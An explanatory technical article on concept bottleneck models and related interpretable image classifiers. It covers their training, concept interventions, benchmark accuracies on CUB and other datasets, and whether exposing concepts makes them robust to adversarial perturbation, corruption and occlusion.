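# Concept-based and inherently interpretable image classifiers: does exposing concepts make them more robust?

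## What a concept-based classifier is, and what it would mean for it to be robust

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird or types of vehicle. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and most have two stages. The first and much larger stage, the backbone, turns the pixels into features, a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that summarise the image. The second stage, often a single linear layer, computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

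The features have no names, which makes it hard to find out why the program chose that class. Nobody decided what feature number 307 should respond to, and it may respond to several unrelated things. CLIP, a widely used backbone that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, has an image encoder with about 86 million parameters. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) remark in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* that no human-scale analysis can trace a prediction through all of them.

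A concept-based classifier first scores an image for concepts, meaning features that a person can name or recognise (a striped wing, a hooked beak), and then computes the class from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its usual name and form. The concept predictor g maps an image x to k concept scores, and the head h maps those scores to class scores, so the whole model is h(g(x)). The layer of k scores is called the concept layer, or bottleneck, because the head receives information about the image only through it.

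For bird photographs Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts and a linear head, so that

score of one class = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ + b,

where c₁ is the score of the first concept, w₁ is the weight of that concept for that class, and b is a constant. Each product is the contribution of one concept to one class, and the list of products is the explanation. A person can also overwrite a concept score and recompute the class, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the X-ray can correct that one score and read off the new diagnosis. Some builders train g on concept labels that people supplied; others take their concepts from language models, from the network's own features or from stored example patches.

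Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* that an ordinary convolutional network also has the form h(g(x)). Its g produces generic features rather than concepts. So if a concept-based classifier is more robust than an ordinary one, the reason must be what the middle layer represents and how g learned to produce it, since both classifiers have the same two-stage form.

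### Explanations inside the computation and explanations added later

The older way to explain a classifier is post hoc, after it has been trained. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, list the common post-hoc methods, including LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction; saliency maps, which mark influential pixels; and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a trained network is to a named concept.

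Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using a separate explanation to make sense of a black-box model. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even agreement on every prediction would not be enough. Rudin's example is a model that predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race, so a stand-in model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but it would wrongly suggest that the original model used race as an input. Explanations of image classifiers have a similar problem. Saliency maps tend to mark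 edges, and on one photograph of a dog the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Koh and colleagues tested a post-hoc method of extracting concepts from an ordinary network. They trained linear probes, small classifiers that predict a concept from the network's internal features. On the bird images, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, against about 3% for the concept layer of a bottleneck model. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is somewhere in the network, not that the class prediction uses it. In a bottleneck model, the concept scores are a step in computing the class prediction, which is what people mean when they call such a model inherently interpretable.

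That advantage is real, but it covers only half of the model. The weights of h show exactly how the class follows from the concept scores, but not how g computes those scores, and g is usually a deep network as opaque as any other. A score labeled "striped wing" might respond to stripy bark behind the bird. Koh and colleagues accept that interventions make sense only to the extent that the scores match the true concepts. They add that a check on held-out images can miss a shortcut if the same shortcut works on those images.

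### Robust to what, and in which part of the model

Roughly, a classifier is robust if its output stays the same when the image changes in ways that should not matter. Researchers have tested concept-based classifiers against several quite different kinds of change.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that an attacker computes in order to alter the output. Usually no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, and the attacker searches within that limit for the most damaging change. In the hardest version of the test, the attacker knows every weight in the network. A corruption is damage that nobody chose, such as sensor noise, blur, fog, compression or dead pixels. The tester applies each type of damage at several strengths and reports average accuracy, so a model can pass even though a few particular patterns of noise would make it fail.

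A change of background can mislead a classifier even when the object is clear. Suppose every robin in the training set appears against the sky, and the robins in the test set stand on grass. A network that learned to count blue sky as evidence for "robin" will make mistakes on the test set. A link between a feature and a class that holds in training but fails elsewhere is called a spurious correlation. Occlusion hides part of the evidence. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with about 40% of it hidden. An unusual pose makes the evidence look unfamiliar. Protection against one of these changes may not carry over to the others. For example, a network that ignores backgrounds is not necessarily safer from an attacker who alters the bird's pixels.

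In an ordinary classifier, the class is the only output that can fail. A concept-based classifier also outputs concept scores, which can fail separately from the class. In an invented example, a toy model with three concepts and two classes receives a photograph of a woodpecker. From the concept scores, its head computes the woodpecker score as 2 × striped wing + 2 × red crown, and the sparrow score as 1 × striped wing + 5 × cone-shaped bill.

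| Photograph | Striped wing | Red crown | Cone-shaped bill | Woodpecker score | Sparrow score | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | woodpecker |
| Altered copy A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | woodpecker |
| Altered copy B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | sparrow |

In copy A the class stays the same, but the explanation no longer includes the striped wing, which had supplied more than half of the woodpecker score. In copy B the class is wrong, even though a user who counts every concept above 0.5 as present gets the same list as before, striped wing and red crown. Copy A's scores are farther from the original, at a straight-line distance of 0.8 compared with about 0.47 for copy B, yet only copy B's class changed. The direction of the change matters more than its size here because this head puts a weight of 5 on the bill.

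If the concept scores do not change, the predicted class cannot change, because the head receives no other input. However, the scores can change without changing the class, since many different lists of scores lead to the same class.

The failure in Copy A can still do harm, because people act on these explanations. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) describes a knee X-ray on which an attacker drives the score for bone spurs very high without changing the predicted severity of the arthritis. A docter who trusted the explanation might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient does not have. Corruption can do similar damage without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that such failures are hard to spot, because the model still returns a prediction with a concept explanation.

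Occlusion makes it harder to say which outputs should stay stable. If a branch hides a woodpecker's wing, the class should still be "woodpecker", but the score for "striped wing" ought to fall if the concept predictor g is meant to detect only what is visible. A score that stays the same might be a sign that g is inferring the wing's appearance from the rest of the bird.

### Self-explaining networks and the demand for stability

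Work linking built-in explanations to robustness predates the bottleneck model. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) required that people can understand an explanation, that it reflects what drove the prediction, and that similar inputs get similar explanations. They showed that popular post-hoc methods fail the last requirement. When they added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the network's predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed considerably.

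Their alternative, the self-explaining neural network, computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)cₖ(x).

The c's are concept scores, which the network learns without concept labels. The θ's are weights, and unlike the fixed weights of a linear head they come out of a second network that computes them afresh for every image. Left alone, this would be no easier to interpret than any other deep network. So Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola required that, for images x close to a given image x₀,

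‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖c(x) − c(x₀)‖

for some constant L. In words, the weights may change only about as fast as the concepts do. A penalty during training pushes the network towards this behaviour. It cost little on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting.

The condition ties the weights to the concepts, but not the concepts to the image. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this by perturbing an image of a 9 so that the network still classified it as a 9 but its concept scores resembled those of a 2. Across the test set, a perturbed image's concept scores were typically closer to those of some image of a different digit than the scores of unperturbed images of the same digit are to one another.

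They also attacked a network whose weights are constants and whose concepts are distances to stored example digits. Because its weights never change, this network gets a perfect score on the stability measure of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola no matter how much its concepts change, and they did change under attack. A concept bottleneck model with a linear head also has fixed weights after training, so the stability of its explanations depends entirely on g.

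### The claim and the objection

Rasheed and colleagues argue most strongly that concepts improve robustness. Photographs contain a great deal of variation that is irrelevant to the class, and adversarial perturbations exploit it. If g passes on only a short list of relevant concepts, most of that variation never reaches the head. They define a model's vulnerability as ‖∇ₓf(x)‖, the rate at which the output changes as the pixels change. For h(g(x)), the chain rule splits this gradient into two factors, the sensitivity of the concepts to the pixels and the sensitivity of the class to the concepts. They expect the product to be smaller than for an ordinary network, because g filters out irrelevant variation and h works on a compressed summary.

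Koh and colleagues also argue that the background is less useful to a network that learns concepts than to one that predicts the species directly. Many species have striped wings, so the training images for "striped wing" show many kinds of scenery, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts any single species.

Both arguments depend on g learning to discard what is irrelevant. The chain rule alone cannot show that the concept-based product is smaller, because it applies just as well to an ordinary network, which also has the form h(g(x)). If the scores carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which researchers call leakage, some of the irrelevant variation still reaches h. Koh and colleagues themselves do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, and they say that any improvement depends on the concepts and the kind of shift.

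Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, observe that a concept-based model outputs both concepts and a class label, so an attacker can target either. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, adds that naming the concepts makes the model easier to attack. Someone who knows a little dermatology could suppress the concept "irregular border" so that the model classifies a malignant skin lesion as benign and gives an explanation that looks clinically plausible.

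These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a bottleneck could keep the predicted class stable while its concept scores change a lot. Published attack studies reach opposite conclusions, and *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to researchers using one word for both stability of the class and stability of the concepts, under different kinds of perturbation. Experiments have to settle whether g filters enough to protect either one.

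### The datasets

Most of those experiments use a few image collections. CUB-200-2011, from Caltech, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with 312 yes-or-no attributes and the locations of 15 body parts. Concept models often use only 112 of the attributes. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same values by majority vote, so a bird can be labelled as having black wings even when its wings aren't visible in the photograph. Caltech also warns that some of the images overlap with ImageNet, so a backbone trained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the bird test images.

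ImageNet itself, in its standard form, covers 1,000 everyday and specialist categories and labels the class only, so anyone who wants concepts for it has to get them elsewhere. RIVAL-10 fills part of that gap with about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as truck. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) describes its labels: 18 attributes, each marked present or absent in every image, with an outline of where each one appears. (For attributes like "metallic" or "wet" the outline is simply the whole object.)

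*Beyond PASCAL* describes Pascal3D+, which adds 3D annotations to 12 categories of rigid object. An occluded version hides a set share of each object. Pascal-Part outlines the parts of objects, such as the wheels of a car, so a tester can check whether a concept corresponds to the same part in different images.

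## Classifiers trained to predict labelled concepts first

CUB includes labels for concepts as well as species, so a builder can train the concept layer directly on the concept labels. Koh and colleagues did this for the birds and for 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded each knee for arthritis and recorded ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which served as the concepts. Each training example is a triple (x, c, y) of an image, its concept labels and its class.

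Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. The layers up to and including the resized one are g, and the rest are h. After training, the model needs only the image to make a prediction.

A hypothetical model has three concepts (curved beak, striped wing, long tail) and two classes (hawk and crane). Its head weights are (2, 1, 0) for hawk and (−1, 0, 2) for crane. A photograph shows a hawk with a curved beak, a plain wing and a long tail, so the correct concept labels are (1, 0, 1).

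| | Curved beak | Striped wing | Long tail | Hawk score | Crane score | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | hawk |
| Beak score falls | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 | crane |
| User sets beak to 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | hawk |

The hawk score minus the crane score is 3 × beak + wing − 2 × tail. With the wing and tail scores shown, the model predicts "hawk" only while the beak score is above 0.4. Anything that pushes the beak score below that, such as a shadow, blur or an attacker, changes the label. In the last row, someone who can see the curved beak intervenes by correcting the beak score.

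### Two losses and three ways to train

Training uses a concept loss L_C and a class loss L_Y. For the birds, both are cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. When the beak is curved, a beak score of 0.9 gives a concept loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.3 gives 1.20. The class scores 2.0 and 0.5 convert to probabilities of 82% and 18%, so the class loss is 0.20 if the first class is correct. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses.

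**Independent training** fits the two parts separately, and the head learns from the true concept labels:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and h minimises Σᵢ L_Y(h(cᵢ), yᵢ).

Here i indexes the images and j the concepts. The head learns from clean lists such as (1, 0, 1) but then receives lists such as (0.9, 0.2, 0.7).

**Sequential training** fits g in the same way, freezes it, and trains the head on the predicted scores:

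h minimises Σᵢ L_Y(h(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

The head can now adapt to g's typical mistakes. If g predicts tails poorly, the head can learn a smaller weight for them.

**Joint training** fits both parts at once:

g and h minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(h(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

As λ approaches 0, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network. A very large λ gives the same result as sequential training.

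The hawk's tail score shows how λ trades the concept loss against the class loss. The tail is long, so the concept loss pushes the score up from 0.7, but a long tail counts towards crane, so the class loss pushes it down. With the head weights above, the two losses balance at a λ of about 0.26. The score rises towards the true value at λ = 1 but falls at λ = 0.01, where "long tail" starts to mean something closer to "long tail, and not a hawk", which is a case of leakage. The training scheme also affects how well the model withstands attacks.

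Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee dataset and λ = 0.01 for the bird dataset, CUB. The small value did not visibly reduce concept accuracy on CUB, probably because all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so recognising the species helps reduce both losses.

### Accuracy in 2020 and since

The original results, now mainly of historical interest, were these. Knee grades run from 0 to 3, and the knee columns give root-mean-square errors.

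| Model | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 | – |

On the X-rays the concept layer cost no accuracy. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the concepts suit the task unusually well, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. On the birds the best concept model was 2.4 points behind. (All three versions beat the ordinary network when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds.)

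Reported accuracies for the joint model on CUB differ by 23 points across papers. It identified 80.1% of species correctly in 2020. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured 72.6% with a smaller backbone. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports 57.1% for the joint model, 82.0% for the newer variant PS-CBM, and 84.4% for a linear classifier without concepts. On photographs of food, the same paper finds that even the joint model matches the concept-free classifier, at about 93%. Because the 23-point spread is larger than the gains reported for most new variants, accuracies are worth comparing only within a single paper.

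It is also unclear how much of the CUB accuracy comes from the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the original concept labels that a person assigned to each photograph, without the images. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. This is far below 70%, although it isn't a strict ceiling, because a single crowd worker labelled each image and a graded score can carry more information than a yes or no.

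The same audit found that those labels agreed with the majority-vote labels, which most models train on, for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A concept predictor that reported only what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the usual test. Models that score 95% must be predicting features that are typical of the species but that nobody saw in the photograph.

### Correcting concepts by hand

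Koh and colleagues used the radiologists' findings as the corrections for the X-rays. Making two corrections per image reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Correcting concepts was harder for the bird images because the head in the sequential and joint models takes raw, unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so no number obviously means "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who can see the wing colour can label every wing-colour concept at once. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts.

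Interventions worked best after independent training, which trains the head on true concept labels, the same kind of values that a person supplies. But a jointly trained knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when the true findings replaced its predicted ones, because its scores no longer matched the findings they were named after.

Checking 112 concepts per photograph is slow, so the order matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing the next concept to correct. One picks the score closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Another picks the concept that contributes most to the class scores, adding up |score × weight| over the classes. A third estimates how much the prediction would change:

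expected change = (1 − c) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + c · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

Here c is the current concept score, ŷ is the current list of class probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the lists after setting the concept to 0 or 1. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. For the hawk whose beak score has fallen to 0.3, the rules give:

| Concept | Score | Distance from 0.5 | Contribution | Expected change |
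| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curved beak | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Striped wing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Long tail | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.09 |

The uncertainty rule ranks the beak and tail equally. The contribution rule selects the tail, but correcting its value to 1 makes the error worse by raising the crane score from 1.1 to 1.7. The expected-change rule selects the beak, and correcting that restores the prediction "hawk".

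No rule for choosing which concepts to correct first was best in every test. On CUB, Shin and colleagues needed 12 corrections per image to halve the error when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first, and 43 when they chose at random. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with expert concept labels, the expected-change rule did best, but it beat random choice by a smaller margin.

Shin and colleagues also found that some interventions can greatly increase error. When a part is out of sight, some practitioners set its concepts to 0. Shin and colleagues tried this on CUB images for which the model already had every concept right, so interventions should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. In the hawk example, a bird with its head turned away would get a beak score of 0, and the model would predict "crane" by 1.4 to 0.2. A single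 concept score can't distinguish a part that is absent from one that is just not visible. Koh and colleagues had avoided this problem by correcting only the concepts of visible parts.

The CUB results probably overstate how well interventions work in general. Correcting all 112 concepts brings the error to zero, but majority voting gives each species its own list of concepts, so a full set of corrections reveals the species. On SkinCon, where patients with the same diagnosis can have different concepts, about 29% of predictions were still wrong after all the concepts had been corrected. For models trained sequentially or jointly on SkinCon, interventions increased the average error.

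### When the concept list is too short

If a hawk and a falcon have the same values for all three concepts in the example, no head can distinguish them. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts in synthetic data, about 13% of predictions stayed wrong even after they corrected all the remaining concepts. Model designers have responded by letting more information through the concept layer or adding a path that bypasses it.

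**Concept embeddings.** Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each concept score with a vector. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture

p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻.

For the hawk's beak, this gives 0.9 v⁺ + 0.1 v⁻. An intervention sets p to 1, which leaves only v⁺. During training, the method sets p to its true value for a random quarter of the concepts, so the head is also trained on corrected values.

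The embedding model's extra capacity helps most when there are few concepts. On a task that sorts photographs of celebrities into 256 classes using six concepts, it was about 5 points more accurate than an ordinary network with no concepts. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues measured 76.9% accuracy for the embedding model and 72.6% for the joint bottleneck model.

Using several numbers per concept makes the classifier's decisions harder to explain. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 16 per concept in one bird experiment. At that size, the single weight of 2 on "curved beak" becomes 16 weights on unnamed features, and the beak can contribute differently to the predictions for two photographs even if both have a beak score of 0.9.

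Saralajew and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a linear classifier on the displayed concept scores alone. It reached 69.7%, about 7 points below the embedding model, so that much of the embedding model's accuracy came from information its user never sees. With per-image concept labels, the gap was 15 points. For the ordinary joint bottleneck, the gaps were 3.6 points and 1 point, respectively.

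The vectors are hard to interpret too. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, used handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. "Digit 2" and "colour 2" therefore always occurred together, so their vectors should have been each other's nearest neighbours, but 13% of the concepts failed this test. On CUB, the concepts whose vectors lay close together varied a good deal between training runs.

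Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also deliberately set some concepts to wrong values, and the embedding model was more robust to a few such mistakes than models with single scores. They suggest that even the wrong vector holds useful information about the class. If so, the label is more stable partly because it depends less on whether the concept is present, which is a drawback in a model valued for its concepts.

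The extra information may not remain usable when the images change, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a test on images of robots in which the concept list left out foot shape. The embeddings still encoded foot shape, even for types of foot absent from training, and a probe trained on those new types recovered it 99% of the time. But a probe trained on the familiar types was right on the new ones only 30% to 90% of the time. The model's head is also trained only on the familiar types, so it has the same problem.

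A more direct fix is to add residual channels, which are extra inputs to the head that have no concept labels and whose content is learned in training. Accuracy recovers, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that interventions then had little effect. Suppose a residual channel adds 2 to the crane score in the hawk example. After the beak score falls, crane leads by 3.1 to 0.8. Correcting the beak score narrows the lead to 2.4 against 2.2, so the answer is still "crane". The explanation also now includes a large contribution from an unnamed input.

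In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to keep the residual channel responsive to concept corrections. Their model learns how the residual inputs, which remain unnamed, vary with the concepts, so that correcting a concept also shifts the residuals that usually go with it. Another training loss penalises wrong class predictions after all the concepts have been corrected. When they cut CUB from 112 concepts to 22, they report that their model is more accurate than competing models and that interventions still work.

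**Probabilistic concept layers.** The models so far treat concepts as separate, although a bird with a yellow body usually has a yellow crown as well. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the network predict a joint normal distribution over the raw concept scores, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance for each pair. When a user moves concept A to a new value a, the expected score of concept B becomes

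μ_B + (Σ_BA / Σ_AA)(a − μ_A),

where Σ_BA is their covariance and Σ_AA is the variance of A. Suppose that the beak and tail scores have covariance 0.5 and variance 1, and that correcting the hawk's beak moves its raw score from −0.85 to 2. The raw tail score then rises by about 1.4, which takes its probability from 0.7 to about 0.9. The user has fixed one concept and improved another without touching it.

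This makes better use of the listed concepts, though it doesn't supply missing ones. On CUB, the stochastic model reached 69.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a plain model that also passes only yes-or-no values to its head, and 69.6% for concept embeddings. Its accuracy also rose faster than theirs over the first few interventions. Because its head receives only zeros and ones, it is also the easiest variant to read. However, the user has to accept that correcting one concept can change others, based on a table of more than 6,000 pairwise covariances.

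Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, objects that the update is only approximate because it conditions on one chosen raw score rather than on the concept being present. Park's alternative learns typical concept profiles, such as "black wings and a black body", and estimates how well each fits the image. After a correction, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the profiles consistent with it, which updates the predictions for the other concepts. This calculation is exact and takes little compute.

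Park's model reached 72.4% on CUB, against 69.9% for the stochastic model and 67.5% for a standard bottleneck. CUB suits this approach very well because its majority-vote labels leave at most 200 distinct lists of concepts to learn. The model led the best stochastic version by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, two collections of small images of everyday objects.

ProbCBM, an older probabilistic model, puts a separate normal distribution on each concept's embedding, so it estimates uncertainty but doesn't model links between concepts. *Measuring What Matters* identifies a weakness in how users correct it. Users would most want to correct the concepts the network can't recognise, but for those concepts the learned vectors for "present" and "absent" are nearly identical, so swapping one for the other has almost no effect.

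### Class templates that allow the model to abstain

A linear head always names a class, even when the concept scores look like nothing in the training set. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, replace it with one template of zeros and ones per class, which they call a class-level prototype. Each template lists the concepts that the class should have. The model adds up the differences between the image's scores and each template,

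d = |c₁ − p₁| + |c₂ − p₂| + … + |cₖ − pₖ|,

and predicts the class with the smallest distance. Suppose the template is (1, 0, 1) for hawk and (0, 0, 1) for crane. The original photograph is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 from hawk and 1.4 from crane. Once the beak score falls to 0.3, the distances are 1.2 and 0.8, and the label flips just as it did with the linear head.

The method also limits how far an image can be from a class's template. It measures the distances between held-out images and their correct templates, and sets a cut-off that 95% of them fall within. It then returns every class whose template is within the cut-off, which may be one class, several or none. With a cut-off of 0.7, the model would return "hawk" for the original photograph and no class for the damaged one.

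The explanation is very easy to read, and accuracy is only slightly lower than with a linear head on the same concept scores: 76.0% against 76.5% on CUB, and 64.8% against 66.3% on a set of skin lesions. A template is cruder than a linear head, however, because a 0 in a template means that the concept should be absent, whereas a weight of 0 in a linear head means that the concept doesn't matter.

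The templates were also more robust than the linear head when the experimenters pushed up to half of the concept scores, chosen at random, to the wrong side of 0.5. One heavily weighted concept can make a linear head go wrong, but no concept can add more than 1 to the distance from a template. The score errors in this test were random, though, whereas a blurred photograph or an attacker would produce correlated errors.

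Abstaining worked less well than it should in theory. The procedure's answer should include the true class for at least 95% of images, provided that the held-out images resemble the test images. On CUB the model gave no answer for 53.3% of test images, and 95.0% of its answers were right. An empty answer can't contain the true class, so coverage over all the test images was about 44%, far below the guaranteed 95%. The CUB model is much less accurate on test images than on training images, and a cut-off based on images that are easier to classify would be too strict for the test set. The model might still be useful to someone who can send half of the photographs to an expert.

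## Concepts taken from language models, from the network's own features and from example patches

Few datasets have concept labels like those Koh and colleagues used, so many builders now take concepts from text, an existing network's features, or patches of training images.

### Concepts named in words

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a trained network, freeze it, and represent each concept as a direction in its feature space. If f(x) is the list of features for an image and cⱼ is the vector for concept j, then

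score of concept j = ⟨f(x), cⱼ⟩ / ‖cⱼ‖².

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, so the score measures how far the image's features extend in the concept's direction.

Someone with example pictures can get the vector for "stripes" by training a linear classifier to separate 50 striped images from 50 plain ones and taking the direction perpendicular to its boundary. The examples can come from a different dataset. Without examples, one can use the vector that CLIP's text encoder gives the word "stripes", because CLIP gives a caption and its picture similar vectors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their words from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

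A linear head computes the class from these scores. Its training loss includes a penalty on the weights w,

λ · [α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²],

whose first term, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many of them to exactly zero. A head with few nonzero weights, called a sparse head, gives each class a rule short enough to read.

A post-hoc CBM is a trained network with a concept layer added afterwards and a new head that computes the class from the concept scores. The name is confusing because the model uses the concepts to make its prediction, rather than to explain a prediction already made.

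On CIFAR-100 this lowered accuracy a lot. A linear classifier on the same CLIP features got 70.1% right, compared with 52.0% for 170 concepts learned from example pictures and 60.0% for 527 concepts from text. The drop was smaller for skin lesions. With only eight dermatological concepts, the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original network.

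Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid, which adds a second linear classifier r that reads the features directly:

class scores = h(concept scores) + r(f(x)).

With the text concepts, the hybrid reached 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a gain of 9 points. The whole gain comes from r, which bypasses the concepts, because the concept part stays frozen while r trains.

CLIP's text vectors fit only CLIP's own image features. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed that restriction and replaced the database with a language model. They asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The second question invites background concepts, so a model built this way may rely on scenery by design. (For CUB they asked only the first question.)

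GPT-3's answers are noisy, so Oikarinen and colleagues delete a candidate concept if

- it is longer than 30 characters;
- it is too similar to a class name (a cosine similarity above 0.85 between text vectors), since "robin" would not explain "robin";
- it nearly duplicates another concept (above 0.9);
- even the best-matching training images have a low CLIP similarity to it;
- the concept layer fails to learn it (a similarity below 0.45 on held-out images, by the measure below).

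For ImageNet, the filters cut a list of 9,087 candidates to 4,380. They hardly affected accuracy and mostly help the person reading the explanation. Switching off any one of four filters changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points. Switching off the near-duplicate filter lowered it by 1 point, possibly because the solver performed worse on the longer list.

The next step trains a linear concept layer on top of any backbone to imitate CLIP. For one concept, let q be the layer's scores for all the training images, and let p be CLIP's similarities between those images and the concept's text. After shifting and scaling both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training maximises

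sim(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where the cubes apply to each entry. Cubing gives most of the influence to the images that match the text best. An image three standard deviations above the mean enters as 27, and one that is one standard deviation above enters as 1. A sparse head with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class then completes the model.

The label-free model was the first CBM to work on ImageNet, with 72.0% accuracy against 76.1% for the ordinary network it came from. On CUB, the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%. Users can still intervene by changing concept scores. One model classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, and lowering the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 corrected the answer.

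### Why a similarity score is not a detection

CLIP's similarity score for "red head" measures how well the words fit the whole picture, including its setting and whatever usually accompanies red heads in captions, although it should depend on whether the picture contains a red head. CLIP also gives scores to phrases that no picture could show. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" among the label-free model's concepts. LaBo, another model that uses CLIP to score phrases from GPT-3, included "often forming flocks with other goldfinches" in its explanation for classifying one bird.

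The similarity also has no natural cut-off between present and absent. The label-free model rescales each concept's scores to an average of 0 and marks a concept "NOT" when its score is below average. On CUB, 23% of the five largest contributions in its explanations were "NOT" concepts, such as "NOT a brown and white color scheme".

Srivastava and colleagues replaced the similarities with Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a photograph and a phrase and returns boxes around likely matches, each with a confidence score. Their VLG-CBM gets its candidate concepts from a language model, as the label-free model does. For each training image, it runs the detector on the phrases for that image's class and discards boxes with a confidence below 0.15. A concept gets the label 1 if a box remains and 0 otherwise. VLG-CBM drops phrases that the detector never finds, such as "loud music". A linear concept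 layer learns to predict the labels using the same cross-entropy loss as a classical CBM, partly from extra training images cropped to a single box. A sparse head then predicts the class from the concepts.

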